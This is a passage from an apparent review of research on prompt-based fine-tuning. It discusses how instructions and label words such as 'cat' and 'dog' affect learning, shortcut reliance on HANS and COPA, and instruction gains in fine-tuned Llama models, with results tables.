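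#### "Cat" and "dog" with a proper instruction

The final comparison is between patterns and label words. T0 often learned much faster from the misleading question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with "yes" and "no" than from the proper question "Based on the previous passage, is it true that" with "cat" and "dog". Webson and Pavlick expect the opposite from people, because someone who understands the proper question only has to discover that "cat" means yes, whereas the misleading question points to the wrong task.

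As evidence that people learn such links quickly, they cite a 2017 study by Ferrigno and colleagues, in which adults learned to match the more numerous of two quantities with a star and the less numerous with a diamond. Without verbal instructions, the adults reached 60 percent accuracy in 18 trials. Models with arbitrary label words often struggled to reach 60 percent on RTE after 64 examples, even with a proper instruction. The comparison favors the models in one respect, because the adults saw each example once and the models saw theirs many times.

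The comparison is unfair to the models in other respects. Comparing quantities is much easier than judging entailment, and 60 percent is only ten points above guessing. On the easier task of classifying film reviews, RoBERTa averaged 89 percent with "cat" and "dog" after 32 examples. A fair comparison would give people and models the same sentence pairs with the same arbitrary answers, but Webson and Pavlick don't report one.

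The comparison between patterns and label words also shows less about recent models. Llama 3.3, unlike ALBERT, could already use the label definitions in its prompt before any training on the task.

#### What sensitivity to label words implies

The same experiments provide evidence that even the older models use meaning. ALBERT scored 22 points higher with "yes" and "no" than with the same words reversed. This gap has to come from a link ALBERT formed in pretraining between "yes" and something that distinguishes entailed pairs from the others. Word frequency or an oddity in the text can't explain it, because only the order of the two words changed.

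Webson and Pavlick accept this as a positive result but add that the models are too sensitive to the choice among words with similar meanings. A link that depends so much on the exact word is narrower than what people mean by understanding, but it is enough to reject the claim that the prompt's meaning makes no difference. ALBERT used information in its label words and showed little sign of using the instructions around them.

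### Shortcuts in the training data

Whether an instruction could help depends on what the model learns from the examples. On many entailment datasets, models can score better by using shared words as a shortcut. HANS, a test set from 2019, exposes models that rely on this shortcut. The premise and hypothesis share many words in every pair, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs. For example, "The president advised the doctor" doesn't entail "The doctor advised the president".

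Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, trained RoBERTa-large with an ordinary prompt on 16 MNLI examples per class. On HANS, the model was right on 98.7 percent of the entailed pairs and 7.4 percent of the others, so it answered "entailment" almost every time the words overlapped. When trained on SNLI instead, it was right on 91.3 and 31.7 percent.

The model was slower to pick up some other shortcuts. In COPA, the task of choosing the likelier cause or effect, some items have cues in the answer choices that give away the correct one without the question. After 32 examples, the prompted model scored 77.7 percent on items with such cues and 76.8 percent on items without them. The gap grew to 4.6 points after 100 examples. Cues that involve both the question and the answers seemed to matter much more. After 32 examples, the model scored 82.4 percent on items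 with them and 53.5 percent on items without them. But Kavumba and colleagues classed items as lacking these cues if most RoBERTa models got them wrong when the answers' words were shuffled, so those items may also be harder for other reasons.

A prompted model relies less on word overlap before fine-tuning than after. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) compared RoBERTa-large before and after fine-tuning on 512 examples per class. They tested the MNLI models on HANS and the SNLI models on the Scramble Test, which also contains misleading overlaps.

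| Model | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no training | 51.1% | 62.6% | 49.7% | 64.7% |
| Prompt, fine-tuned | 84.3% | 54.8% | 88.1% | 50.1% |
| Prompt, fine-tuned with a penalty | 82.7% | 60.2% | 87.6% | 55.4% |
| Head, fine-tuned | 81.4% | 52.6% | 86.5% | 49.8% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the original tasks by more than 30 points and lowered it on both challenge sets. On the hardest part of HANS, median accuracy on pairs without entailment fell below 10 percent. The decline depended more on the number of examples than on the number of training steps. Utama and colleagues attribute it to training sets that contain very few pairs contradicting the shortcut.

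The penalty in the third row discourages the weights from moving far from their pretrained values. It recovered five to six points on the challenge sets but slightly lowered scores on the original tasks. This suggests that the pretrained model had useful knowledge that ordinary fine-tuning partly overwrote. The prompt still did slightly better than the head on the challenge sets, but it did not stop the model from using the shortcut.

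In Webson and Pavlick's preliminary tests, ALBERT transferred reasonably well from RTE to HANS. Instructive and irrelevant patterns gave similar results, but misleading patterns did worse, especially on pairs with many shared words and no entailment. If this result holds up, the wording of a pattern can influence which rule a model learns, and accuracy on RTE alone would not reveal that influence.

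### Arbitrary label words on new kinds of text

All of these HANS results are for informative label words. The untrained prompt has an advantage on HANS because "yes" and "no" already suit the two classes to some extent. "Cat" and "dog" don't, so a model trained with them has no such advantage to preserve and might be even more likely to adopt the shortcut. None of these studies compares names with ordinary label words on HANS, which would test this directly.

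The closest available test comes from Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel, because their models trained on descriptions of the classes and then classified real texts. For sentiment, the training set consisted of 100 single words and short phrases such as "It was terrible." The same fine-tuned models then classified reviews of films, businesses and products. These are the results for RoBERTa-large:

| Test set | Correct words | Random tokens | Mismatched words | Head |
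|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (businesses) | 94.6% | 90.8% | 83.6% | 93.3% |
| Amazon (products) | 94.1% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 93.7% |
| IMDB (films) | 92.1% | 87.4% | 77.7% | 85.7% |
| SST-2 (films) | 91.3% | 84.1% | 78.1% | 86.6% |

Models trained with random tokens lost between 3.8 and 7.2 points, so what they learned transferred to new kinds of text, but less well than with informative words. The experiment can't show whether the tokens made transfer harder or only slowed learning, because Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel did not test the models on more short phrases like those in training. If both models had reached the same accuracy on such phrases, the remaining gap on reviews would be due to transfer alone.

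Raman and colleagues' result with "jack" and "jill" is more encouraging, since their models were trained on full datasets and kept a similar gain in robustness. Raman and colleagues also found that prompting improved accuracy by about 2 percent over a classification head on five sentiment datasets from other sources, but they used ordinary label words in that test. Together, the two studies suggest that arbitrary words hurt generalisation when training data is scarce and may do little harm when it is plentiful. However, the studies measure different things, and neither tests entailment on new data.

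### Instructions after fine-tuning in larger models

In their 2026 study of clinical messages, Fodeh and colleagues compared a plain baseline instruction with one they call prompt-engineered, both before and after fine-tuning. The prompt-engineered instruction adds rules for telling similar labels apart, steps for reasoning through a message, an exact output format and a final checklist. They fine-tuned four Llama models with each instruction. The table gives F1 scores for the nine main codes.

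| Model size | Plain, no training | Engineered, no training | Plain, fine-tuned | Engineered, fine-tuned | Gain after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 27.6 | 24.7 | 66.5 | 77.9 | 11.3 |
| 3 billion | 30.4 | 39.7 | 75.1 | 78.9 | 3.8 |
| 8 billion | 0.0 | 52.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 | 2.8 |
| 70 billion | 64.5 | 68.9 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 0.3 |

After fine-tuning, the better instruction improved the smallest model by 11.32 points and the largest by only 0.26. Gains on the 38 sub-codes also shrank as model size increased, from 10.1 points to 4.4, 0.9 and 0.4. Fodeh and colleagues conclude that large models can partly compensate for a weak task description, while small ones still depend on the description. For the 70B model, the examples seem to have made the extra instructions almost unnecessary, much as 16 examples did for T0++.

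The gain shrinks almost entirely because scores with the plain instruction rise. With the engineered instruction, all four fine-tuned models scored between 77.9 and 79.2, which suggests that they were near the limit of what this training set allows. A model that already scores 79.0 with the plain instruction therefore has little room to improve. The shrinking gain doesn't show that the 70B model ignored the engineered instruction, since it could have used both instructions well.

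The smallest model's results are harder to explain by its reading the instructions. Before training, it did slightly worse with the engineered instruction than with the plain one, so it evidently couldn't follow the extra rules. Yet it gained the most from them after training. It may have learned to use the rules during training. The long, regular text could also have helped regardless of its meaning, as the punctuation did in Webson and Pavlick's irrelevant patterns.

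Each score is a single figure without an error bar. This matters little for the gain of 11 points, but it makes the gain of 0.26 indistinguishable from zero. The comparison also changes the instruction's length, layout and content at once, so any of these could explain the gain. Training the 1B model with an equally long prompt about an unrelated subject would separate these explanations. A score near 78 would mean that the meaning of the rules contributed little, while a score near 67 would mean that the model had learned to use them.
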